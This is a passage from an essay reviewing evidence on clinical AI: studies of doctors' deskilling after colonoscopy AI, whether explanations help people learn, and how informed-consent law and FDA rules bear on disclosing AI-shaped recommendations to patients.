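If K matters as much to her as the harm to the patient and k is zero, she has to be more than 67 per cent sure that PE-TER is wrong to override it. At 60 per cent she prescribes the full dose, although she believes that monitoring would be better. An explanation can change w. If it showed that PE-TER had left out the bleeding, she might become 75 per cent sure and override it. But it does not change K, so with some patients she will still follow advice that she thinks is probably wrong.

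Mansi and Riedl propose that AI systems give physicians information about their legal position along with the medical explanation, such as how notes and audit requests might become evidence in a lawsuit. This could correct exaggerated fears about liability but might also strengthen justified ones, and a doctor who learns that the system logs every override may override it less.

Lebovitz and colleagues suggest that requiring professionals to explain why they overrule an AI might encourage them to investigate its answers. It might equally encourage them to agree, because agreeing would take no writing. A hospital could reduce that risk by asking doctors for a short reason whenever their first judgement differs from the AI's advice, even if they then accept the advice. Doctors would have to record that judgement before seeing the advice, which is when the radiologists formed theirs, and the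 hospital would have to give them time to do so.

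## Long-term studies of clinical skill

Recording a doctor's own judgement before she sees a model's advice is a useful check only while that judgement stays good. Months of working with the model might weaken it, and researchers can detect this only by following clinicians over time and testing them without the AI.

### Deskilling, never-skilling and mis-skilling

The editorial *Reconciling how clinical reasoning is learned in the age of artificial intelligence* (Ong, Sui and colleagues, 2026) names mis-skilling, or learning the tool's errors, as a danger for new doctors alongside deskilling (losing an ability) and never-skilling (failing to acquire one). For example, a trainee who spent a year with the pneumonia model could come to believe that asthma makes pneumonia less dangerous. An explanation might make this more likely, because a screen that lists asthma as lowering the risk shows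 the mistake more clearly than a bare percentage does.

Mis-skilling is also the hardest of the three to detect. A trainee who has learned a tool's mistakes will still do well on ordinary cases, so researchers have to test her separately on the cases the tool gets wrong.

Most of the literature on these dangers contains no measurements of skill. For *AI-induced Deskilling in Medicine*, Natali, Marconi and colleagues (2025) searched three databases, followed up citations and found 22 relevant sources. Six reported interviews about people's attitudes and expectations, and the other 16 were reviews, essays or opinion pieces. The researchers drew 17 concerns from these sources, covering physical examination, diagnosis, clinical judgement and communication with patients. The sources disagree about whether over-reliance causes deskilling or results from it. Both could be true if a doctor who relies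 on a tool loses skill and then has to rely on it more.

The journal accepted this review in August 2025, eight days before a Polish team published the first study to suggest that regular use of AI had made doctors worse at a clinical task.

### The Polish colonoscopy study

In a colonoscopy, a doctor passes a camera through the large bowel and looks for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. The adenoma detection rate is the share of examinations in which the doctor finds at least one. Patients of doctors with higher rates are less likely to develop bowel cancer later. AI tools for colonoscopy mark suspected growths on the live video.

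Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied four Polish centres that introduced an AI tool for colonoscopy in November and December 2021 as part of a larger trial. From then on, examinations were randomly assigned by date to be done with or without AI. The researchers compared examinations in the three months before the tool arrived with those done without AI in the three months afterwards. They excluded the first 100 examinations at each centre after the tool arrived, while staff were getting used to it. The 19 doctors had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies and had an average of 27.6 years' experience.

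| | Before the tool arrived | Afterwards, AI off | Afterwards, AI on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Examinations | 795 | 648 | 734 |
| Adenoma detection rate | 28.4% | 22.4% | 25.3% |

In the 1,443 examinations without AI, the adenoma detection rate fell by 6.0 percentage points (95 per cent interval 1.6 to 10.5). If the tool caused the fall, about one in 17 patients examined had an adenoma that doctors missed but would previously have found.

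### Other explanations for the fall

The days with AI were chosen at random, but examinations were not randomly assigned to the periods before and after the tool arrived, so anything else that changed that winter could have lowered the rate. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI quoted in Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025), warned against concluding that AI alone was responsible.

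One possible cause of the fall is a change in the kind of patient. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme on 1 January 2022, which let the centres take more patients from their waiting lists. The centres did 1,382 of the study's examinations after the tool arrived, compared with 795 in a period of about the same length before. The fall remained after Budzyń and colleagues adjusted for patients' age and sex. But they did not know why 35 per cent of patients before and 40 per cent afterwards had come for an examination, so they could not fully adjust for such a change. Busier doctors might also have hurried, and the researchers had no record of how long each doctor spent inspecting the bowel.

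The adenoma detection rate with AI makes it more plausible that the patients had changed. In earlier randomised trials, AI raised detection by 8.1 points on average. If doctors and patients had stayed the same, the rate with AI should have been about 36 per cent, but it was 25.3. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that the earlier trials overstated the benefit because exposure to AI had already made the participating doctors worse at working without it. On this reading, AI partly makes up for the skill that doctors lose by using it. A group of patients with fewer adenomas would also have lowered the rates both with and without AI.

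Chance may also have contributed. Rates fell the most at the two centres where they started highest, by 12.1 percentage points from 39.7 per cent and by 8.4 points from 29.4 per cent. More ordinary months tend to follow a few unusually good ones, with or without AI.

Even if the tool did cause the fall, the doctors may not have lost any ability. Three months is a short time to forget a skill practised for decades. Budzyń and colleagues suspect that doctors who are used to AI become less motivated and less focused when it is off. They cite an experiment in which doctors' eyes moved less during colonoscopy when AI was running. A lapse in attention can harm patients as much as a loss of skill, but might disappear within days of removing the tool. The doctors also found almost the same number of advanced adenomas, which carry a higher risk of cancer, at 0.062 per examination before and 0.063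 after.

### The Norwegian study

Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, tested what happens when AI is taken away. At three Norwegian clinics, 13 doctors did 5,013 colonoscopies before they had AI, while they used it, and after the clinics removed it. Six had done more than 1,000 colonoscopies, and seven had done between 100 and 1,000. The researchers counted examinations in which the doctor found at least one polyp of 5 millimetres or more, which does not require a laboratory to confirm that the polyp is an adenoma.

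An odds ratio of 1 in the last column means no change from before the AI to after it, and a ratio below 1 means a fall.

| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | Afterwards, without AI | Odds ratio, after against before (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Polish, experienced | 28.4% | 25.3% | 22.4% | 0.69 (0.53 to 0.89) |
| Norwegian, experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% | 0.93 (0.76 to 1.12) |
| Norwegian, less experienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% | 1.03 (0.79 to 1.34) |

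AI helped the less experienced Norwegian doctors while they were using it. After it was removed, neither group differed significantly from its baseline. Pedersen and colleagues report neither deskilling nor lasting improvement.

The two studies' results conflict less than their conclusions, and a modest fall in detection rate would fit both. The interval for the experienced Norwegian doctors extends down to a detection rate of 23 per cent, a fall of about five points, and the smallest fall in the Polish interval is 1.6 points. A rough calculation from the odds ratios suggests that the gap between the two groups of experienced doctors could be due to chance (P of about 0.07).

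Differences in design could also explain the gap. The Polish doctors alternated between days with and without AI, so they may have carried habits from one to the other. The Norwegian doctors knew the tool had been removed. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that deskilling may disappear after the tool is removed. If doctors recovered within a few weeks, an average over the whole last phase would hide the deskilling.

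The Norwegian measure also excludes polyps under 5 millimetres, although much of the benefit of AI in colonoscopy comes from finding small growths. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) cites a randomised trial in which doctors found an adenoma of 5 millimetres or less in 33.7 per cent of patients with AI, compared with 26.5 per cent without it. A doctor who had stopped looking carefully for tiny polyps could therefore drop several points on the Polish measure without any change on the Norwegian one.

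The tool also did not improve the experienced Norwegian doctors' detection rate. Some of them may have ignored it, in which case they could not have lost skill by relying on it.

The results for the less experienced doctors are even harder to interpret. Their rate without AI seems to have risen from 31.9 to 36.3 per cent, but the three who found the fewest polyps at the start did only 56 of the 476 examinations in the last phase. For the other four, the rate barely changed, from 37.5 to 38.8 per cent. The last phase also took place, on average, about 17 months after the first. These doctors would normally have improved in that time, so their steady performance could conceal never-skilling. Only a comparison with similar doctors who trained without AI could have ruled that out.

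A three-year study by Okumura and colleagues found no decline in doctors' performance in examinations done without AI, which the commentary *Long-term learning and not deskilling* calls reassuring. But Pedersen and colleagues point out that doctors may get better with practice over so long a period, whatever effect the AI has on their skill.

### Polyp detectors do not explain themselves

These studies measure the effects of AI assistance, and their results apply only indirectly to explanations. The tools advise the doctor by marking a possible growth on the screen, but they do not show whether the software responded to its colour, outline or surface pattern. Nobody in the studies saw a version that gave reasons, so the results cannot show whether reasons would have protected the doctors' skill or weakened it further.

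Budzyń and colleagues list explainable AI and cognitive forcing among the possible remedies for deskilling, but they tested neither. Explanations may not help with finding polyps, which depends mostly on searching the bowel wall carefully, because an explanation arrives only after the software has found something. It could teach a doctor what a flat adenoma looks like, but it can't make her look behind folds in the bowel wall. Explanations seem more likely to affect skills of judgement, such as deciding whether a fever after surgery means sepsis.

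### Learning from an explanation with and without a recommendation

*Do People Engage Cognitively with AI?* (Gajos and Mamykina, 2022) directly tested whether people learn from explanations. Members of the public looked at pictures of two meals and chose the one with more fat, protein, carbohydrate or fibre. Each question depended on one fact, such as that avocados are a significant source of fat. Each fact came up in three questions about different meals. The first tested what participants already knew, the second came with some form of help, and the third tested what they had learned.

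The researchers measured learning as the share of the possible improvement that a person achieved:

learning = (score after − score before) / (1 − score before).

Someone who was right half the time at first and three-quarters of the time at the end would score (0.75 − 0.5) / (1 − 0.5) = 0.5. If a person's accuracy fell, the researchers divided the fall by the starting accuracy instead.

A simulated AI gave a different form of help in each of three experiments, which had between 221 and 268 participants each. Every experiment also included two comparison conditions without AI. Participants in both learned whether their answer was right, and in one they also read the explanation after answering.

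| Help from the AI | Learning with the AI | Told only right or wrong | Explanation after answering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recommendation and explanation together | 0.21 | 0.19 | 0.33 |
| Own answer first, then recommendation and explanation | 0.12 | 0.16 | 0.35 |
| Explanation without a recommendation | 0.34 | 0.14 | 0.32 |

All three kinds of AI help improved participants' answers while the help was on the screen. But participants learned more than they did from simple right-or-wrong feedback only when the AI gave an explanation and left the decision to them. A repeat of the experiment with new participants gave the same result. Gajos and Mamykina think that people who already have a recommendation can act on it without working through the reasons. By contrast, someone who is told only that avocados are a significant source of fat has to use that fact to choose a meal.

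The second row is a concern for hospitals that ask doctors to commit to an answer before seeing the advice. That design may make doctors less likely to follow wrong advice, but here it produced no measurable learning. Perhaps participants kept their answer or switched to the AI's without thinking about why the two differed.

The experiments do not show what an explanation adds to a recommendation, because no participant received a recommendation alone. The three AI designs were also tested in separate experiments, so comparing them relies on simple feedback having produced similar results across those experiments. The AI was always right, participants had no special expertise, and the final test came within minutes. Doctors might read explanations more carefully when a patient's life is at stake, or they might forget them by the next shift.

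The explanations also differed from most of those in medical software. "Avocados are a significant source of fat" is a fact about food that also applies to the next meal, whereas a heat map or "lactate, 11 points" describes only one model's output for one patient. If the meal explanations had been wrong, the design that taught people the most might also have taught them the most errors. Miller's proposal to show doctors evidence without a recommendation therefore looks promising for learning, provided the evidence is accurate.

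### Medical students who used AI for a year

Teng and colleagues' experiment measured how students answered questions with AI explanations, which is different from what they could do later without them. Yang, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *AI literacy mediates AI assisted diagnosis participation and critical thinking*, followed 372 senior medical students for longer, over 12 months of hospital rotations in which they used AI under the supervision of experienced doctors. According to Ong and colleagues, the tools included programs that interpret X-rays and scans and decision support built into patient records.

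The students completed questionnaires at the start, after 6 months and after 12. Those who used AI more at the start had higher critical thinking scores a year later, after the researchers allowed for earlier scores. A student one standard deviation above the average for AI use scored about 0.24 standard deviations higher. "AI literacy", an understanding of how such systems work and where they fail, accounted for part of this association. The researchers reported that part as 38 per cent, but their estimates of the indirect and total effects (0.142 and 0.237) imply 60 per cent. The association was weaker among students who cared more about performing well than about learning.

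As Ong and colleagues note, the students reported these outcomes themselves. Working with AI may have made them feel more critical without making them better at diagnosis, and nobody tested them on patients or cases with the AI off. The study also had no group without AI, and most students' reasoning probably improves during a year on the wards. Keen students might both volunteer for AI-assisted work and learn faster from everything else. The study did not compare tools that gave reasons with tools that did not.

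In a similar survey, *Association between generative AI dependence and medical students’ clinical reasoning*, Wei and Wang (2026) found the opposite. Students who depended more on chatbots and similar programs rated their own clinical reasoning lower (a standardised association of −0.32). Both findings could be right, because Wei and Wang measured dependence, not how often students used AI. A student who works out each diagnosis before checking it with a chatbot may use AI heavily but hardly depend on it. But Wei and Wang did not measure reasoning at the start, so students who already doubted their reasoning may have turned to AI for help. Their questionnaire also covers styles of thinking, and they say that its scores do not show how accurately a student diagnoses.

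### A trial that could settle the matter

To find out what explanations do to skill, researchers would have to vary the explanation, wait, and then take everything away. They could randomly assign trainees to work for a year without AI, with a model's advice alone, or with the same advice and an explanation. All of them would take a test without AI at the start and another at the end. The effect of the explanation would be

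(last score − first score) with explanations − (last score − first score) with advice alone.

The last test would need both ordinary cases and cases of a kind that the model tends to get wrong. Suppose every group initially scores 50 per cent on each kind.

| Training | Last test, ordinary cases | Last test, cases the model gets wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Without AI | 70% | 66% |
| Advice alone | 62% | 58% |
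| Advice with explanation | 69% | 45% |

In these invented results, trainees who saw advice alone learned less than those without AI, an effect called never-skilling. Trainees who also saw explanations learned almost as much about ordinary cases as those without AI, but they picked up the model's mistakes too. If only one case in ten were one the model gets wrong, the overall score would be about 67 per cent with explanations and 62 per cent with advice alone, so the explanations would look like a success.

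Such a trial would need far more people than the Norwegian study had. If trainees' improvement had a standard deviation of 8 points, researchers would need about 63 people in each group for an 80 per cent chance of detecting a difference of 4 points. They would need about 250 in each group to have the same chance of detecting a difference of 2 points.

Budzyń and colleagues call for randomised crossover trials, in which each doctor works both with and without AI. This design needs fewer participants, but it suits this question badly because a trainee who has learned something from an explanation will carry it into the next phase. Assigning trainees to separate groups avoids this problem. One group could see the explanation without the recommendation, as in Gajos and Mamykina's study. Other trials, with experienced doctors, could test for deskilling. Repeating the final test after three months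 without AI would help to distinguish a lapse in attention from a lasting loss of skill.

The researchers could not ethically plant errors in a tool that trainees use on real patients. They could instead use mistakes that the model already makes, with a supervisor checking each decision, or run the whole trial on simulated cases. Either way, they would have to correct whatever the trainees had learned wrongly before letting them work alone.

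## What patients are owed: explanation and informed consent

Even a doctor whose judgement is sound needs the patient's informed consent before operating. Informed consent is a competent person's voluntary agreement to a treatment after receiving and understanding the information needed to decide. If a model helped shape the doctor's recommendation, that information might include something about the model.

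### How much a doctor has to disclose

Doctors normally have to describe the diagnosis, the proposed treatment, its risks and benefits, the alternatives, and what may happen without treatment. Legal systems differ on how much detail this requires. Under the professional standard, a doctor must disclose what a reasonable doctor would disclose in the same circumstances. Under the reasonable-patient standard, a doctor must disclose whatever a reasonable person in the patient's position would consider significant, which lawyers call "material" information. *Informed Consent and Medical Artificial Intelligence* (Cohen, 2020) reports that American states are split about evenly between the two standards, and that some require informed consent only for surgery and other invasive procedures.

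The United Kingdom moved from the professional standard to a patient-centred one with the Supreme Court's decision in *Montgomery v Lanarkshire Health Board* (2015). Nadine Montgomery was a small woman with diabetes, which tends to make babies larger. There was a 9 to 10 per cent chance that her baby's shoulders would get stuck during a vaginal birth. Her obstetrician did not mention this, because she thought the danger of serious harm was very small and that most women who knew about it would ask for a caesarean. The baby's shoulders did get stuck, and he lost his oxygen supply and was born with cerebral palsy.

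The court ruled for Montgomery, holding that doctors must take reasonable care to make patients aware of material risks and of reasonable alternatives. A risk is material if a reasonable person in the patient's position would attach significance to it, or if the doctor knows, or should know, that this particular patient would. The judges added that doctors do not meet this duty by bombarding patients with technical information or collecting a signature. In *McCulloch v Forth Valley Health Board* (2023), the same court held that deciding which alternatives are reasonable is a matter of professional judgement. A doctor who rules out an option based on a model's output might therefore not have to mention the option, provided that a responsible body of doctors would also have ruled it out.

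### An operation recommended partly on a risk score

Mr Osei, an invented patient based on one of Cohen's hypothetical cases, is 66 and has cancer confined to the prostate. He can have the gland removed or choose active surveillance (regular blood tests, scans and biopsies, with treatment only if the cancer grows). His surgeon, Dr Lind, was leaning towards surveillance until she saw a model's estimates of the chance that the cancer would spread within ten years, which were 24 per cent under surveillance and 8 per cent after surgery. The estimates came with no explanation. She now recommends surgery. She tells Mr Osei both figures and warns him of a 40 per cent chance of lasting incontinence or erectile dysfunction, but she does not mention the model.

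The right choice depends partly on how much he minds those side effects. Let v be how bad he thinks they would be compared with the cancer spreading, on a scale where 1 means equally bad. If surveillance carries no such side effects, surgery is better for him when

v < (24 − 8) / 40 = 0.4.

Mr Osei puts v at about 0.3, so he agrees to the operation. If the true risks were half as high, at 12 and 4 per cent, the threshold would be 0.2 and surveillance would suit him better. His decision therefore depends heavily on two numbers, and he doesn't know where they came from.

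Dr Lind might owe him three separate kinds of information about the model.

| Possible duty | What she could tell Mr Osei | What she would need to know |
|---|---|---|
| To say that she used AI | A computer model changed her recommendation | Only that she used it |
| To say how reliable the AI is | How often the cancer spread in men with the same score, including men similar to him | The results of validation studies |
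| To say why it produced this output for him | Which of his test results raised the estimate most | A faithful explanation of the calculation |

People debating consent often treat these duties as one. Telling Mr Osei that a model was involved would not help him judge the 24 per cent figure, but good evidence that the figure was reliable might, even if nobody could say how the model had arrived at it.

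### Saying that AI played a part

Cohen doubts that American consent law generally requires doctors to disclose their use of AI. A patient who sues usually has to show that the doctor failed to disclose a specific risk, that the risk occurred, that the patient or a prudent person would have decided differently if told of it, and that no exception such as an emergency applied. If the operation leaves Mr Osei incontinent, he will struggle to show the first of these, because Dr Lind warned him about incontinence, and the source of her advice, which she left out, is not a risk of surgery.

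Cohen looks for precedents that fit better. In *Perna v. Pirozzi*, a patient asked for one surgeon but two of that surgeon's colleagues operated, and the court held that the patient could sue. In *Moore v. Regents*, a doctor did not tell his patient that he planned to develop a cell line from the patient's spleen cells for profit. A model differs from both cases because it usually contributes to a recommendation without replacing the doctor, and hospitals ideally adopt it for the patient's benefit. Someone could still argue that it is like an undisclosed substitute, or that it distorts a doctor's reasoning as a financial interest does.

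He mainly compares AI with the other things that influence a doctor's recommendation. A doctor may draw on half-remembered lectures, journal articles and her last thirty patients, and nobody expects her to list them. Disclosing everything would also bury the important risks among trivial ones. A vague line about "machine learning" on a form would be easy to add but would tell patients almost nothing.

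Cohen finds a duty more plausible when the model is highly opaque, when it has an outsized role in the decision, when a hospital uses it to cut costs, or when the treatment is surgery. A doctor who falsely denied using AI when a patient asked might also be liable. Dr Lind's model is opaque, it reversed her recommendation, and the treatment is an operation, so Cohen's general doubts apply less strongly to her case than to most.

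Justia Verdict's *Is Informed Consent Necessary When Artificial Intelligence Is Used for Patient Care* (2024) rejects the comparison with a journal article and argues that patients should know how and why a doctor arrived at her advice, including whether she worked with an AI model. The two do differ, because an article reports what happened to a group of patients and leaves Dr Lind to decide whether it applies to Mr Osei, while the model supplies a conclusion about Mr Osei himself. The model is more like a colleague who read his file and changed Dr Lind's mind, and many surgeons would mention that colleague to the patient.

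Hatherley (2024) rejects the duty to disclose more thoroughly in *Are clinicians ethically obligated to disclose their use of medical machine learning*. He limits his claim to systems that support decisions and do not change after approval. He also asks only whether silence is wrong, and leaves open whether disclosure would be better.

He considers an argument from Findley and co-authors that AI use is material because many patients would decide differently if they knew about it. He replies that this cannot settle what doctors must disclose. In a homophobic society, many patients might refuse treatment from a gay doctor, but that would not oblige doctors to disclose their sexuality. He also argues that people who avoid algorithms that outperform humans are irrational, so a "reasonable" patient would not mind their use. This assumes that the algorithm performs better for the patient in question.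 If Mr Osei wants to know about the model because he doubts that it suits him, his wish is reasonable. Under *Montgomery*, a risk can also be material even if he alone considers it significant, provided that Dr Lind knows or should know that he does.

A second argument appeals to rights. In a 2020 paper, Thomas Ploug and Søren Holm defended a patient's right to refuse diagnosis and treatment planning by AI. They based it on a right to act on rational concerns about society's future, such as the concern that AI might take control of key institutions. A patient can use this right only if she knows that AI is involved in her care. Hatherley objects that the same principle would let patients refuse any medical practice they had a rational concern about, and that hospitals would have to run a second set of services without AI. This objection is strong where AI is built into scanners or heart monitors,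 but weaker in Mr Osei's case, because he could ask Dr Lind to set the score aside and no new equipment would be needed.

### What surveys have found

Cohen suggested using vignettes to test whether patients consider AI use significant, which is partly an empirical question. MedPro's *Artificial Intelligence and Informed Consent*, a guide to managing legal risk, cites an online experiment of this type, *Patient perspectives on informed consent for medical AI* (Park, 2024). Its 1,000 South Korean respondents rated how important different kinds of information would be before they agreed to treatment. They rated information about the doctor's source as more important when she had consulted an AI tool than when she had consulted a human radiologist. This counts against treating AI as just another influence on the doctor. But people may call almost anything important if a researcher asks about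 it, and the ratings do not show that anyone would have refused treatment.

Gerdes cites a 2021 Danish survey by Ploug and colleagues, in which 1,027 people chose between hypothetical hospitals. The doctor's final responsibility for treatment decisions accounted for about 47 per cent of the weight in their choices, the AI's explainability for 27 per cent, and testing for discrimination for 15 per cent. The panel in Geneva had similar priorities, putting human review first. Respondents valued explanations, but this kind of survey does not measure whether they would have understood one.

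Older surveys are less relevant. Cohen discusses one from 2017, with over 11,000 respondents, which found that 27 per cent of people in the UK and 69 per cent in Nigeria would let a robot perform major surgery if studies showed that it did better than a doctor. It did not cover what a human surgeon should disclose. Cohen also points out that attitudes will change as AI becomes common, and that how much patients know about it depends partly on what doctors already have to disclose.

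### Saying how reliable the estimate is

Supporters of disclosure also point out that a model may work worse in a new hospital or for some groups of patients. Hatherley replies that a hospital should fix such a model, restrict its role or stop using it. If patients have to accept the risk, responsibility shifts away from the developers, hospitals and regulators who could have reduced it. In *Disclosure as Absolution in Medicine*, Spector-Bagdady and London (2025) likewise want to separate respect for a patient's autonomy from the duties to do good and to treat patients fairly.

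They are right that a signature doesn't make a bad model safe, but even a good model has limits that matter to the person deciding. Suppose the estimates are accurate on average, but Mr Osei has a benign enlargement of the prostate as well as cancer. The validation study included 80 men like him who chose surveillance. The cancer spread in 12 of them, or 15 per cent, and the true rate could plausibly be between 9 and 24 per cent. If surgery cuts this risk to a third, as in the model's estimates, the threshold is (15 − 5) / 40 = 0.25. That is below his v of 0.3, so he should probably choose surveillance.

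Existing law gives firmer support for disclosing the reliability of a risk estimate than for disclosing the use of AI. The law already requires Dr Lind to describe the risks of surgery and surveillance. If she says "24 per cent" when the evidence for men like Mr Osei suggests a lower and less certain figure, she has described one of those risks badly, whether the figure came from a neural network or a printed table.

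Whether a doctor has to mention the model could also depend on its reliability. Cohen imagines a doctor who consults astrology or a Magic 8-Ball, a toy that gives random answers. Any patient would want to know about that. A validated model is different because there is good evidence that it works. Cohen considers a rule that would require doctors to disclose their use of AI only when such evidence is missing. He then asks why the law would not instead require the evidence before hospitals use the model.

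Unequal performance is a harder problem. *Race in the Machine*, an article in the *Virginia Law Review*, argues for reforming informed consent because medical AI probably encodes the unequal care that people of colour have received. Hatherley sees a double standard, since nobody asks doctors to disclose their unconscious biases. However, a doctor usually has no measurements of her biases to disclose, whereas a hospital can compare a model's error rates between groups. A hospital that has found a gap would find it hard to justify keeping the result from the patients it affects.

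### Reasons, values and the chance to object

Bjerring and Busch argue in *Artificial intelligence and patient-centered decision making* (2021) that black-box medicine conflicts with shared decision-making, in which doctor and patient exchange information and decide together. If Mr Osei asks why his cancer is more likely to spread than his neighbour's, Dr Lind can only say that the computer estimated a higher risk.

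Hatherley doubts that doctors would be unable to answer basic questions of this kind, and adds that if they were, disclosing the use of AI would not help them. The second point is correct, but it applies only to the duty to disclose that AI was used. Bjerring and Busch's complaint is that reasons are missing, and disclosing the use of AI would not supply them.

Another reply is that patients rarely hear the full reasoning of a human expert. If Dr Lind had relied on thirty years of experience, she could not have listed every case behind her recommendation, and Mr Osei's consent would still have been valid. This is a good reply to anyone who demands a complete account of the model, but even a partial account can help a patient supply a fact that the doctor has missed. Suppose Mr Osei had a urinary infection shortly before his blood test and doesn't know that this matters. Infections can temporarily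 raise the level of PSA, a protein that doctors use to monitor prostate cancer. If Dr Lind told him that a high PSA result had raised the estimate most, and that infections can cause one, he might mention the infection.

Ploug and Holm emphasise this ability to object in another paper from 2020, on "contestable" AI diagnosis. They argue that patients need to know how the system uses their data, its possible biases, how well it performs, and how the work is divided between the system and the staff. Most of this is general information that a hospital could print in a leaflet. Only the information about how the system uses the patient's own data comes close to explaining the individual result, and even there Mr Osei needs to know little more than that the system took his PSA result into account.

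Values can also enter a recommendation without anyone noticing. Rosalind McDougall (2019) criticised IBM's Watson for Oncology, a program that ranked cancer treatments, because its ranking did not reflect the patient's own values. As Hatherley describes the problem, the ranking put length of life ahead of quality of life. A program that recommended the treatment most likely to prevent Mr Osei's cancer from spreading would in effect set v at zero. It would recommend surgery to every man in whom surgery reduced that risk, however much he feared incontinence.

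Hatherley replies that textbooks contain value judgements too, and that these do little harm if the doctor knows what they are and discusses the options properly. Gerdes defends ranked lists because they can help a patient think about what he wants, whereas a patient given many treatments in random order may have to compare them two at a time and become exhausted. In XDECIDE, a cancer care system she describes, human experts discuss the ranked options before the patient and oncologist receive a report. Both replies depend on somebody knowing what the ranking maximises. Dr Lind could meet McDougall's objection by giving Mr Osei the risks separately and asking how he feels about each, but she cannot do this if the program outputs only the word "surgery".

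*AI and the need for justification (to the patient)* (Muralidharan, Savulescu and Schaefer, 2024) similarly holds that a medical decision can be justified to a patient only if it is compatible with the patient's values and preferences. Justifying a decision in this way differs from explaining the model. Even a perfect list of the factors behind the 24 per cent would not show that surgery suited Mr Osei, and a surgeon who did not understand the network at all could still show him how the choice depended on v.

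### How lay people used explanations of radiology reports

Patients can benefit from an explanation only if they can use it. In *Investigating the role of AI explanations in lay individuals' comprehension of radiology reports*, Genc, Ahsen and colleagues (2025) tested whether lay people can, using 4,302 American crowd workers recruited in spring 2019. Participants read a sentence from a radiology report, such as one saying there was no evidence of erosion in two small bones of the ear, and judged whether it described a normal or an abnormal finding. The researchers randomly assigned them to work without AI, to see an AI's verdict, or to see the verdict and the words it was based on. For one sentence, the AI suggested "normal" because of the words "normal" and "clear".

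At least three people judged each sentence in each condition, and the researchers scored the majority's answer. Overall, explanations raised the odds of a correct answer by about half. The benefit was clearest for sentences that the group without AI had got wrong.

| AI's verdict on these sentences | Correct with the verdict alone | Correct with verdict and explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 76.4% | 88.9% |
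| Wrong | 25% | 50% |

The second row is unusual because explanations in most other experiments did not protect people from wrong advice. Genc and colleagues suggest that participants noticed when the words had nothing to do with the diagnosis. Readers had good reason to doubt an AI that called a finding abnormal because of the words "left" and "canal". But the reported percentages are consistent with only 20 majority answers in each group, 10 correct with explanations and 5 without, so the difference could be due to chance. The abstract and results are also inconsistent. According to the abstract, explanations helped more when the AI was confident, but in the results the effect appears when its confidence was low.

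Nobody in this experiment was ill or had to choose a treatment. The task was also unusually easy to check, because the evidence was in the sentence on the screen, whereas Mr Osei can't check "PSA counted most" that way. The AI was a simple program that had learned from at most 727 sentences, so its mistakes could look silly. A modern language model would probably give a more sensible reason for a wrong answer, and in Xu and colleagues' experiment such explanations made lay people's losses from wrong advice even larger.

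### Can persuasion produce valid consent?

Suppose a hospital adds a fluent paragraph to the prostate model's estimates. The share of men who accept surgery rises from 50 to 65 per cent, but the share who can state the main risks of both options stays at 40 per cent. The paragraph has persuaded some men to accept surgery without improving patients' understanding of the main risks.

This does not make every man's consent invalid. A patient who understands the risks and alternatives, and would choose surgery anyway, has made an informed choice even if the paragraph misdescribes the model. But if Mr Osei agrees because he reads that his scan shows aggressive growth, and neither the scan nor the model's calculation supports this, his consent rests on a false belief about his illness. Dr Lind may not be to blame if she passed the text on in good faith, but he is still misinformed. In law, much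 would depend on whether the false statement misled him about a material risk or an alternative.

Before using such text, a hospital could check for this problem by asking patients to describe the choice in their own words and by testing the text on volunteers, with some estimates known to be wrong. If the volunteers agreed to surgery just as readily when the estimate was wrong, their agreement would show little about whether surgery was right for them. Better understanding should make patients' decisions depend more on the facts, so sometimes more patients will refuse.

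### What the doctor can pass on

Dr Lind cannot tell Mr Osei more than she knows. Cohen quotes an article in which Schiff and Borenstein ask whether physicians will know if a system's training data represented a particular patient's population, or how its error rates differ between groups. If Dr Lind has never seen the validation study, she cannot say how reliable the estimate is for a man with an enlarged prostate.

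An explanation can lose accuracy at each stage between the model and the patient. Suppose it is faithful to the model in 80 per cent of cases, doctors interpret a faithful explanation correctly 80 per cent of the time, and patients then understand the doctor 70 per cent of the time. Only 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.7, or about 45 per cent, of patients would get a correct account. Training doctors to communicate better would raise the last figure, but even perfect communication would leave the total at 64 per cent. Doctors also have to interpret validation results and explain them to patients, but those results don't depend on a post-hoc method being faithful.

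Cohen suggests that doctor and patient could change the model's inputs together and see how the recommendation changes. Dr Lind could enter the PSA result from before Mr Osei's infection. If the estimates fell to 12 and 4 per cent, both would see that the operation no longer suited him, without needing an explanation of the network. This would take time that many clinics lack. Cohen also worries that people trust an algorithm more when they can adjust it, whether or not it deserves their trust, and that patients might be given "a shiny toy" instead of answers to their real concerns.

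The hospital, which often knows more about a model than the doctor does, could share responsibility for informing patients. Cohen describes a Utah case, *Nguyen v. IHC Medical Services* (2012), in which a child died after a ventilator failed while staff were moving him. The ventilator was on loan for a sales demonstration. The appeal court held that a hospital has its own duty to obtain informed consent when it authorises unfamiliar equipment. Few courts have followed the decision, and it concerned a ventilator rather than a risk score. But if the same duty applied to AI, the hospital would have to give Mr Osei the figures for men like him, even if Dr Lind had never seen them.

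## What the law requires

A hospital can tell Mr Osei how well the prostate model works for men like him only if somebody has measured it and given the hospital the figures. Consent law doesn't require the company that sells the model to do this, but laws on medical devices, health software and data protection sometimes do. Several also require some kind of explanation. These laws differ in who must receive the explanation, what it must cover and which systems they apply to.

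### The American exemption for reviewable software

In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical devices, which include most software that helps diagnose or treat disease. The 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 exempts decision support software that meets four conditions.

1. It does not analyse medical images, signals from laboratory equipment, or patterns such as a heart trace.
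2. It displays, analyses or prints medical information, such as symptoms, test results or clinical guidelines.
3. It supports or gives recommendations to a health professional about preventing, diagnosing or treating a disease.
4. It enables the professional to "independently review the basis" for its recommendations, so that she does not rely primarily on them.

A developer whose software meets all four conditions does not have to follow the FDA's requirements for devices, which can include review before sale. The FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), which is nonbinding guidance, recommends how to meet the fourth condition. The developer should name the intended patients and the inputs, and describe in plain language how it built and validated the algorithm. That description should let a doctor judge whether the data represent her patients. The software should also show relevant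 facts about the individual patient and flag any missing data.

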